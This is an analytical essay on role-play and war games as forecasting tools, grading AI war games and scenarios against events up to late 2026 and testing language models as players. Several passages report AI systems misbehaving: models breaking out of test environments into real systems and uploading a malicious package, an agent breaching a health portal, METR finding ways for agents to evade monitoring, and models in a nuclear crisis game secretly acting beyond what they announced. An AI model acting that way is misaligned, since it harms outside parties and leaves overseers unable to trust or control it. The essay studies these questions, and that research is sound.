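Diplomats and managers are often told to consider the other side's point of view. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation before predicting its decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Other students who played the parties were right 60 per cent of the time.

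In an earlier test with a similar result, Armstrong gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and had them discuss the situation from the decision-makers' point of view. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles. So a security adviser who asks her staff to imagine how China's leaders would react may gain little, even if the staff try hard, unless some of them play those leaders and respond to the others' moves.

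One of Armstrong's cases complicates this conclusion, because no opponent took part. The American drug company Upjohn had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug that regulators wanted off the market. None of the 83 groups that played its board withdrew the drug, and 76 per cent decided to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn did. But of 71 people asked what they would do as individuals, only 2 per cent chose to fight. When another research team had people cast a board member's vote without attending the meeting, 39 per cent voted to withdraw the drug, but none of the boards that met did.

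RAND's Day After exercises, in which every player advises the same president, resemble Upjohn's board more than the river talks. The Panalba case suggests that such a game can still show how people act once they have a role and colleagues. But it is a single case, and 84 per cent of game theorists' predictions for it were correct, slightly more than the role players managed.

Role players may also do better partly because more people contribute to each forecast. The steelmaker's board had ten members, so each forecast came from ten students, whereas the students using their own judgement worked alone or in pairs. George Wright, in a commentary summarised by the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), compares role-playing with the Delphi method, in which panellists see one another's forecasts and reasons and then revise their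 own. Research on Delphi found that the improvement in accuracy came from the reasons. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having ten students discuss the steelmaker's decision for an hour without roles and then make a forecast. If they did as well as the role players, exchanging arguments would be enough to explain the improvement.

### How solid is the result?

Role players beat game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen only once in 256 times (½⁸), so luck is unlikely to explain it. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The role players' accuracy ranged from 29 to 90 per cent, and with only eight conflicts, the 95 per cent interval for their average is about 45 to 79 per cent. Even that interval assumes the eight are a random sample of conflicts, which they aren't.

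Researchers chose the conflicts, and Armstrong admits that researchers may prefer cases whose outcome would surprise an expert, which would make experts look worse than they are. If this selection explained role-playing's advantage, role-playing should help much less in conflicts that experts find easy. Green found that role-playing removed 49 per cent of the game theorists' errors in the four conflicts they found easiest and 45 per cent in the four they found hardest. This suggests that selection doesn't explain the advantage, but the test is weak because each group has only four conflicts.

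The lists of outcomes are a more serious problem. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute was over. Someone who knows how a dispute ended can easily describe the true outcome more precisely than the false ones, or leave out a plausible alternative. A list also makes forecasting easier, because the forecaster doesn't have to think of the outcome herself. The right answer wasn't always clear either. Five raters compared the options with what happened, and for three conflicts most of them thought no option matched completely. Green therefore had them score each option's usefulness from 0 to 10. The role players' choices averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and a random choice 4.1, so the role players' advantage doesn't depend on which option counts as correct.

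Recognizing the real case seems to have made little difference. The researchers asked participants whether they knew it. One of the 170 students who played the steelmaker's board did, but she couldn't recall the board's decision and kept quiet about the case.

Armstrong's team forecast the football strike before it happened, which is the best kind of evidence. They wrote the description of the dispute from press reports of February 1982, before negotiations began. Six of ten role-plays ended in a strike, and in July, well before the players walked out, a newspaper printed Armstrong's prediction that they would. However, Armstrong and Green report the 60 per cent differently. Armstrong gives it as the share of role-plays that led to a strike, while Green's table gives it as the share that were correct on a list that distinguished long, medium and short strikes. If a strike of any length counts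 as correct, the role players did worse than the game theorists, 88 per cent of whom forecast a strike, according to Green.

The game theorists may not have used much game theory. They answered by email and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green acknowledges that there is no evidence they built formal models. So role-playing beat the judgement of people who know game theory, but we don't yet know how it would do against a carefully built model.

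The result most needs a replication by somebody with no stake in it. Armstrong supplied four of the six conflicts in the first study and also handled its review. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), he discloses that he expected reviewers to reject such a surprising paper, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. Armstrong also asked researchers who believed in game theory to repeat the work, but none seems to have done so. *Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012) did test role-playing independently, but it studied groups agreeing on sales forecasts, which is a different task.

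### From pay disputes to AI

Avin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that role-play can forecast better than unaided judgement. That is fair for the kinds of dispute Green and Armstrong studied, but an AI crisis differs from those disputes in important ways.

Armstrong concludes from the little evidence available that matching players to roles isn't critical. When Green gave some steelmaker roles to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers, those groups were right about as often as the others. This may be because the students already understood what nurses and football players want, and anybody can imagine wanting more pay. But no player, whether expert or student, knows what it is like to run a country that has lost control of its computers.

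Most of the conflicts also had two main parties, and the advantage may disappear when there are more. Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University have held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of office will nominate for president, with players representing states, interest groups and politicians. Up to 1984 they were right 13 times out of 18, but in the 12 elections for which Armstrong could compare them with opinion polls, both methods were right eight times. An AI race with two governments, several companies and a worried public is more like a convention than a pay dispute.

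Each of Green's descriptions also stopped just before a single decision, while a race game involves a series of them. If players had a 62 per cent chance of matching reality at each decision, independent of the others, they would get three in a row right only 24 per cent of the time (0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62). In practice it could be worse, because once players decide differently from the real governments, they face a situation those governments never will.

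On the other hand, Armstrong expects role-playing to have its greatest advantage when large changes are likely, as they are with AI, because experts then have no relevant experience to draw on. But a method can beat the alternatives and still be wrong most of the time. In the artists' protest, role-playing was right in 29 per cent of runs, and the alternatives did worse.

Green could look up what Syria did in the river dispute. No government has yet faced a rogue superintelligence, so researchers can't directly score a game about one. They could instead test the method on smaller AI disputes that are still undecided. For example, ten groups could each role-play a dispute over whether a regulator will make a company withdraw a model, and the researchers could publish the results before the regulator decides. After thirty such disputes, they would know whether role-playing predicts the decisions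 of AI companies and regulators, though applying that finding to a catastrophe would still require a large extrapolation.

### The successes people remember

Military war-gamers often point to history. Armstrong retells one of the best-known cases, from David Halberstam's history of the Vietnam War. High-ranking American officers used role-playing to test a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing was better than either. President Johnson's government chose limited bombing, and it failed.

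The game correctly predicted an important consequence, but it is less clear that it predicted a decision. The decision in Washington went against its recommendation. The option of not bombing was never tried, so the conclusion that it would have worked better remains untested. Retellings have also simplified the story. Knowledge at Wharton's *role playing as a forecasting tool* says that not bombing did better than both alternatives and that the administration ignored the prediction, but it leaves out the military advantages of unlimited bombing.

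The US Naval War College's games simulating war with Japan have an even higher reputation, because of Admiral Nimitz's remark that only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise. Taken literally, the remark also means that the games failed to prepare the navy for pilots who would deliberately crash into its ships. Perhaps American officers playing Japan wouldn't have ordered such attacks, or perhaps the idea made no sense until Japan was losing badly. Either way, running more games with the same kind of player might not have revealed the tactic.

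Nimitz's praise is also hard to assess without knowing what else the games contained. A college that plays out a war year after year will try most of the obvious moves, so much of what later happens will look familiar. A game counts as a prediction only if it indicates that some events are more likely than others. If Japan attacks the Philippines first in one run and somewhere else in another, an officer can remember whichever run proved right.

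Businesses remember their games selectively too. In the late 1990s, managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played how rival generators would behave in a new market. The managers ignored the result because it was so far from what they expected. One of them later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future" and that the company had suffered for ignoring it. If the forecast had been wrong, ignoring it would have been sensible, and the manager would have had no reason to mention the exercise.

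Suppose military staffs play 200 games about possible wars, and each has a 5 per cent chance of matching later events by luck. About ten will match. Historians will write about those ten, and the other 190 will stay in the archives. The mock conventions avoid this problem because they have a complete list of hits and misses and an easier method to compare them with. Without both, 13 correct predictions out of 18 would have seemed remarkable.

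### Turning runs into a probability

Armstrong uses the share of runs that end in an outcome as his forecast of its probability. If management's offer leads to a strike in four of five runs, he predicts an 80 per cent chance of a strike. Five runs are too few to support a figure that precise.

Suppose seven groups play the cabinet whose power grid an AI agent has attacked, and five of them (71 per cent) order a shutdown. The 95 per cent interval for the true chance of a shutdown runs from roughly 29 to 96 per cent, so a shutdown may be the exception among such groups or almost a certainty. If the true chance were 29 per cent, five or more of the seven groups would order a shutdown about once in 40 times, and if it were 96 per cent, five or fewer would do so about as often. With 50 shutdowns in 70 runs, the interval would narrow to roughly 59 to 81 per cent.

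All of this assumes that the runs are independent. If the same facilitator runs all seven games, her tone of voice, her rulings and her choice of what to mention first affect every group. The correction for teammates who influence each other also applies to runs that share a facilitator. Here, ρ measures how alike her runs are. If ρ is 0.3, seven runs are worth 2.5 independent ones. Running more games wouldn't solve this, because 100 would be worth only 3.3. Seven facilitators running one game each would provide more information than one facilitator running a hundred. This matters for the Intelligence Rising study, which had only three facilitators.

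Repeating a war game doesn't correct a misleading briefing. Armstrong suggests about ten runs, five using one description of the situation and five using another, and more if the results differ. He also suggests asking some players to act as they themselves would in the role and others to act as they think the real decision-maker would, because nobody knows which instruction gives better forecasts. If all five groups given the first description order a shutdown and only one of the five given the second does, then 60 per cent of the groups order a shutdown, but the useful finding is that the decision depends on the description of the attack.

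Even a precise figure would only be the chance of a shutdown in this scenario, under these rules and with players like these. A forecast about the world also depends on how likely such an attack is, which is a given in the game, and on whether real cabinets would behave like the players. If the chance of an attack by 2035 is 10 per cent, and real cabinets behave exactly like the players, the chance of an attack followed by a shutdown is about 7 per cent (0.10 × 0.71).

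The other step is to ask whether real cabinets behave like the players, and Green's conflicts offer a rough check. The most common outcome was right in seven of the eight conflicts, and in those seven it came up in 67 per cent of runs on average. If shares like these were accurate probabilities, it should have been right in about five of the eight. The most common outcome may therefore be more likely to happen than its share of the runs suggests, but with eight conflicts the difference could easily be luck. Nobody has shown that outcomes which occur in 80 per cent of runs happen 80 per cent of the time in reality.

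Repeated runs of a war game are better at showing that something can happen than at ruling it out. If one cabinet in ten cuts the power to its own capital to stop an AI agent, planners know that reasonable people might do so and can prepare for it. But an outcome with a 10 per cent chance in each run has about a 35 per cent chance of never appearing in ten runs (0.9 to the power of ten). Organisers who never see a cabinet cut the power may wrongly conclude that none would.

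## How have predictions drawn from AI war games held up?

Few AI war games have produced a forecast that anyone can check. RAND says it runs its Day After exercises to understand how the United States should "respond to and prepare for" developments in AI, so an exercise can be useful even if its crisis never happens. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has predictive accuracy as its stated goal and lists war games among the things that informed its forecast. The designers of Intelligence Rising made no dated predictions, but they reported patterns from games played up to July 2024, and more than two years of events have followed.

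### What the games contributed to AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that about 25 tabletop exercises informed their scenario, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. They don't seem to have said which events in the story came from the games. The credits on the AI Futures Project's website list "more than a dozen" exercises, with hundreds of different people, which is consistent with about 25.

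Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described how the team produced it in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. Most of the technical forecasts came from sources other than the games. The team estimated computing power early on and copied the numbers into the story. To choose the AI's goals, they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The games therefore probably contributed more to the human decisions. In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's model in early 2027, and the US government then becomes much more involved. Later, after signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

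Nobody has had to make any of those decisions yet. The exercise also starts in April 2027 of the scenario, after the theft, so unless earlier versions started sooner, the games explored a period that is still in the future. The grades AI 2027 has received so far mostly reflect its analysis of technical trends.

How the authors chose events also makes the story hard to grade. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely option will leave it out every month, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once in two years (1 − 0.97²⁴ = 52 per cent). The authors therefore tried to include a realistic number of strange events, even though they knew each one was unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. If those goals turn out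 to be wrong, that is very weak evidence against the forecast, but readers can only know this if the authors publish a probability for each detail.

### How the forecast has done so far

The AI Futures Project first graded its own predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each numerical result as a pace, where 100 per cent means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65 per cent. The average over individual predictions was 75 per cent, but the authors didn't use it as the overall figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they didn't want one subject to dominate.

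Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that even 65 per cent was too generous. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by the authors' own estimate, that speed-up was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. This was a good objection at the time, because a forecast can be accurate about data-centre construction and still be wrong about the mechanism that drives the scenario.

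In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The table combines results from the two gradings.

| Prediction | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025 | Technical | 74.5% |
| Leading company has annual revenue of $18 billion | Economic | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Technical | 0 to 2 months |
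| Chinese models are about six months behind | Technical | About four months on one index |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | Human decision | No sign of it by August |
| Leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Human decision | Not achieved by August |
| The public becomes much more concerned with AI | Human response | No change in the chosen survey |
| China steals a leading model | Human decision | Not due until 2027 |

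The forecasts about people and institutions have done worse than the technical ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls public concern the scenario's biggest error, though the authors wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. But there are only three such results, and slower technical progress may partly explain them. At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, an event the authors expected 14 months after publication would take almost 19 months, moving it from June to November 2026. China's leaders therefore had less to react to in August than their counterparts in the scenario.

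The authors' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. One of their milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of reaching it by late 2029, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the delay. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date to mid-2028. By August his was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

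Then METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. These estimates largely answer the objection in Second Thoughts, although METR would not be surprised if overall progress were really anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

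Everyone who wrote AI 2027 now thinks that a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent. Judged by its writers' revised dates, AI 2027 would have seemed too fast in January and roughly right in November, though the milestone hadn't arrived by November.

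The revised dates also leave out most of what a war game could contribute. Since August, the forecasts have described what will happen if development goes as fast as technically possible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Players of the AI Futures exercise spend four hours deciding whether governments or companies will slow AI down.

### Intelligence Rising against events

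The facilitators of Intelligence Rising recorded patterns in how people behaved, so their findings come closer to a test of war gaming itself. Public events from August 2024 to early December 2026 provide a rough check on those patterns. In the table, a pattern is "borne out" if important events fit it and none of similar importance goes against it, and "contradicted" if the reverse is true. It is "mixed" if some important events fit it and others go against it, and "not yet testable" if the evidence would normally be secret or the situation hasn't arisen.

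| Pattern in the games | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react late or do too little | Borne out | American measures followed the incidents; Europe's earlier law may not cover them |
| Companies promise safety but neglect it | Mixed | OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, but left gaps in its monitoring |
| Rivals steal AI secrets | Not yet testable | A successful theft may stay secret |
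| Companies and states form national blocs | Mixed | Anthropic worked with the US military and fought with it |
| Cooperation comes from above | Mixed | The White House set deadlines, but company leaders had asked for a slowdown |

The US government acted after AI models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents involving its models between 30 July and 9 September 2026. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

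The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, well before these incidents. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers tests like Anthropic's. This fits the finding of Gruetzemacher and colleagues that even governments which acted early often did too little. However, both late action and inadequate early action would fit the pattern they describe, which makes it very hard to contradict, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

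Companies' conduct on safety has matched the games less closely. In the Paris game, every team kept racing after the facilitator warned of a catastrophe. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also dropped a planned release because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Both decisions slowed OpenAI relative to its rivals. However, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began.

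Outsiders also can't see how real companies divide their researchers, though the facilitators could see this in the game. Companies choose which figures to publish, so the prediction that a company neglects safety in private may be impossible to grade fairly without a leaked budget.

Predictions of theft have a similar problem. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against the kind of attack current AI agents could carry out. In November, Lifland and colleagues thought China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model too. These are informed opinions about how easy theft would be, and they don't show that a rival has stolen anything.

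Anthropic is the best counterexample to the prediction of national blocs. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) reported in April that the American armed forces were still using its Claude models in operations while the company and the Pentagon quarrelled over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a game with one or two players on each team, the American company and the American government can settle such a quarrel in five minutes. Real companies also join international groups without their government. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month with six countries, but the United States didn't sign.

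Cooperation has come partly from the companies themselves. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Players of Intelligence Rising seldom did anything similar, perhaps because only one team could win. But calling for a slowdown commits a company to much less than agreeing to one, and Amodei now wants legislation to impose it. If Congress passes a law that companies asked for, the facilitators could count it as cooperation imposed by government, and their critics could count it as cooperation the companies chose.

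### Real rogue agents and the Robot Insurgency

The closest match between a game and real events is RAND's Robot Insurgency, reported in October 2025, in which uncontrolled AI agents carry out a cyberattack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes how its models broke into real systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, and by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached an Australian government health portal.

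RAND can't claim this as a successful prediction. It gave no date or probability, and the designers wrote the rogue agents into the briefing, so the players didn't predict them. The players contributed a set of recommendations.

| What players wanted | What governments and companies did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fast identification of the attacker | Companies disclosed incidents involving their own models, sometimes months later |
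| Better analysis of AI systems | The White House accord led to company safety teams and outside auditors |
| A way to shut agents down | OpenAI built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds |
| Cooperation with China | Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call |
| Continued AI research for defence | OpenAI paused work on its strongest models for 11 days, then resumed |

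Players wanted to identify the attacker quickly, but in the Australian case the delay was in disclosing the breach. It happened in June, and the government heard about it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). Nobody in Robot Insurgency played the company whose agents had escaped, so the game could not show an executive deciding whether to call the president. Designers could easily add that role, and probably should given the Australian case.

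The shutdown system comes closest to being a recommendation that someone carried out. But it works on OpenAI's own computers, where the company controls the hardware. It would not have helped the players much, because they faced agents that had already spread around the world. Many players thought that an effective response "might be nearly impossible".

The two situations also differ in scale. The attack in the game killed 26 people, while Australia's prime minister called the health-portal breach unacceptable but its direct effects minor. A government that responds to minor breaches with voluntary commitments might still use electromagnetic weapons after a deadly attack, so its restraint in 2026 doesn't contradict what the players recommended.

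Robot Insurgency begins with a disaster and leaves out the smaller incidents that have given real governments months of warnings. If a larger attack comes, officials will already have auditors, company contacts and opinions about who is to blame. This experience may help them respond, or it may lead them to assume that the next break-in is another failed test. RAND could find out which by giving half its groups a history of minor incidents before the attack.

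### Would an informed observer have needed a game?

Much of what the games got right was easy to predict without them. Someone who knew how slowly governments had made cars safer could have predicted in July 2024 that regulators would act after an accident. The AI Futures Project reports that its exercise always includes cyberattacks, but real cyberattacks are so common that anyone could correctly forecast more of them without playing.

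In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years to 2026 that was less detailed than AI 2027, and he and his colleagues don't credit war games for it. It correctly predicted AI systems that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million, and a government decision to impose sweeping controls on chip exports, but it also got many things wrong. His later success with AI 2027 may therefore owe more to Kokotajlo himself than to war games.

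Other forecasts offer only a loose comparison with AI 2027's pace of 70 to 90 per cent, because the forecasters answered different questions and a cautious forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, rating 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay forecasting AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided.

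A survey by AI Digest, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, comes closer because some of its questions overlap with the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, which helped with that analysis, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on the coding benchmark by the end of 2025. The real score was 81, so they were too optimistic about coding, as AI 2027 was. Their forecast of AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the real figure, while AI 2027's forecast for OpenAI was about 10 per cent too low. This favours the scenario, but revenue growth can be extrapolated without a game.

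A fair test of war games would use specific questions about human decisions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptic about AI 2027, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. The prediction has a date, but its author could accept METR's whole estimate and still deny that the speed-up is meaningful. A prediction such as "Congress will require outside testing of the most capable AI models by 31 December 2027" leaves much less room for argument.

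The test also needs forecasts from people who know as much about AI as the players but haven't played. Suppose players give that law a 20 per cent chance of passing and the comparison group gives it 40 per cent. The players get the better Brier score if it doesn't pass (0.04 against 0.16), and the comparison group does if it passes (0.36 against 0.64), so a single question is weak evidence of which group forecasts better. If the groups' scores differ by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, researchers would need about 125 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if one event could settle many questions, as the break-ins of summer 2026 might have done.

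RAND could collect the forecasts with little effort by adding a few dated questions to the end of each exercise and sending the same questions to invited experts who couldn't attend. It should also ask both groups before the exercise, since the experts who attend may already be better forecasters. Intelligence Rising's designers could do the same with their five patterns by writing down now what would count as a government acting early in 2027.

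## Can language models stand in for human players?

An experiment like Stanford's game about an AI weapon would need nearly 1,000 experts to reliably detect an effect of 20 percentage points, and hardly any organiser could recruit that many. Language models are always available. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expect AI players to complete hundreds of runs in hours, whereas people would need months to complete dozens. Models can also play games with free-text moves. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, had a model play through a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people.

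Some researchers want to use models as a less expensive substitute for human players, which is useful only if people would have made similar decisions. Others want to know how the models themselves behave, because governments may act on their advice. A third group uses models to help people play or run games. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model that imitates human players badly may still write a good scenario.

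### Imitating human players

The most detailed test of how closely language models imitate human players is now old. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the Stanford game, and compared them with an enlarged sample of 214 experts in 48 teams. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion among six invented players and then listed the team's decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The number of actions that matched in this way was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

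These counts overstate how closely the models match human players, because a "match" only means that the difference was not statistically significant. With 80 simulated games per set-up and 48 human games, a difference of up to 18 percentage points would still count as a match for an action that teams choose about half the time. The counts also treat every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon fire automatically.

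The simulated discussions were less lifelike than the decisions. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, and this "farcical harmony" persisted even when the researchers told the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, also made no significant difference to the team's decisions. This is a serious flaw in a substitute for human players, because one reason to use people is to see how hawks and doves persuade each other.

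Small changes in the set-up did affect the choices. When the models wrote a longer discussion, the teams chose more actions and more aggressive ones. Adding the president's three priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

Hogan and Brennen found that the personalities of simulated leaders can affect whether conflict breaks out. They built Snow Globe, a system in which models can play, advise or adjudicate, and used it to simulate a dispute between two invented countries over a province. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, 4 when one was a dove and the other a hawk, and 14 when both were hawks. The difference between 1 and 14 is far too large to be due to chance, although the difference between 1 and 4 could be.

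The two results may be compatible. Snow Globe's descriptions gave each leader a goal, such as avoiding war "at all costs", whereas the Stanford study's descriptions covered what sort of people the players were. Snow Globe also used a separate AI player for each leader, while the Stanford study had one model write every player's lines. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time.

The problem persists in newer models. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings as student groups in four crisis simulations. Three were about international disputes and one about a wildfire. Each group represented a government or organisation and picked one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

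In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Choosing at random from such menus would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models were then hardly better than guessing. However, they did move to harsher actions in the second round, as the students did.

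The study seems to have assigned only one group of students to each government or organisation, so it doesn't show how often two groups in the same role would have agreed. If they would have agreed only half the time, Gemini's 54 per cent in the first round is about as good as imitation can get. The students were also not officials, so even a model that copied them perfectly might not predict well what a cabinet would do.

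### A cautious America and a logical Russia

A game at George Mason University shows how a model that imitates people poorly could change the course of a crisis. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 each advised the American president in December 2023. Both faced the same crisis, which the organisers had adapted from a Stanford scenario. An American destroyer had broken down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces were blocking the ships sent to help it. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

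The human committee threatened force, launched cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 emphasised high-level talks and tried to limit the confrontation. China then attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwanese-held island groups, in the game against GPT-4, but backed down in the game against people. The human committee's general show of resolve may have deterred China from attacking the islands, even though the committee had privately decided not to defend them.

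That explanation rests on one run of each version. Americans played China, and the organisers say that they didn't fully separate these players from the human committee's conversations. The players may have responded to what they overheard as well as to the committee's moves. Still, GPT-4 was cautious in this game, whereas in the Stanford game it had been more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets. A researcher therefore can't correct for an AI player by assuming that it is always too aggressive.

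The university later tried using a language model as the opponent, a role that is often hard to fill. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés from NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Under its prompt, the model had to weigh Russia's strategic aims, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before making one national decision each turn.

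The model put the attachés under pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented the boarding as an attack. The attachés split between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. Such a split is useful to an organiser who wants to find out where an alliance might divide.

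The model was less convincing as an imitation of Russia. Outside experts and attachés found it too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, and it once proposed an Arctic environmental conference that served no obvious Russian goal. Wolfe points out that the prompt penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Putin's attitude to risk. A better prompt might therefore produce a more believable opponent. But if the organiser has to specify when Putin would take a wild gamble, the model is only acting out her forecast.

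### When models play each other

The most alarming results come from games without human players. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play leaders of invented nations, and every model showed some initial escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both that study and the Stanford game, said the AI was "always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

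Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which makes 21 games. Every turn had three phases:

1. In *reflection*, the model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
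2. In *forecast*, it predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence.
3. In *decision*, it announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Because the models announced and chose their actions separately, Payne could measure deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the range, where actions began to involve nuclear weapons, they exceeded its announcements 70 per cent of the time.

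At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, twice because the accident rule turned a smaller nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into total war. Eight of the 30 available actions involved a concession, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In its four games against other models without an early deadline, it was restrained and lost every time. In the eight games with an early deadline, it won six and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had taught it to be restrained, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this. An evaluator who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other differences between the scenarios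 may explain part of the change.

Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with a big enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions while its opponent attacked would lose territory. The set-up named one side as the aggressor.

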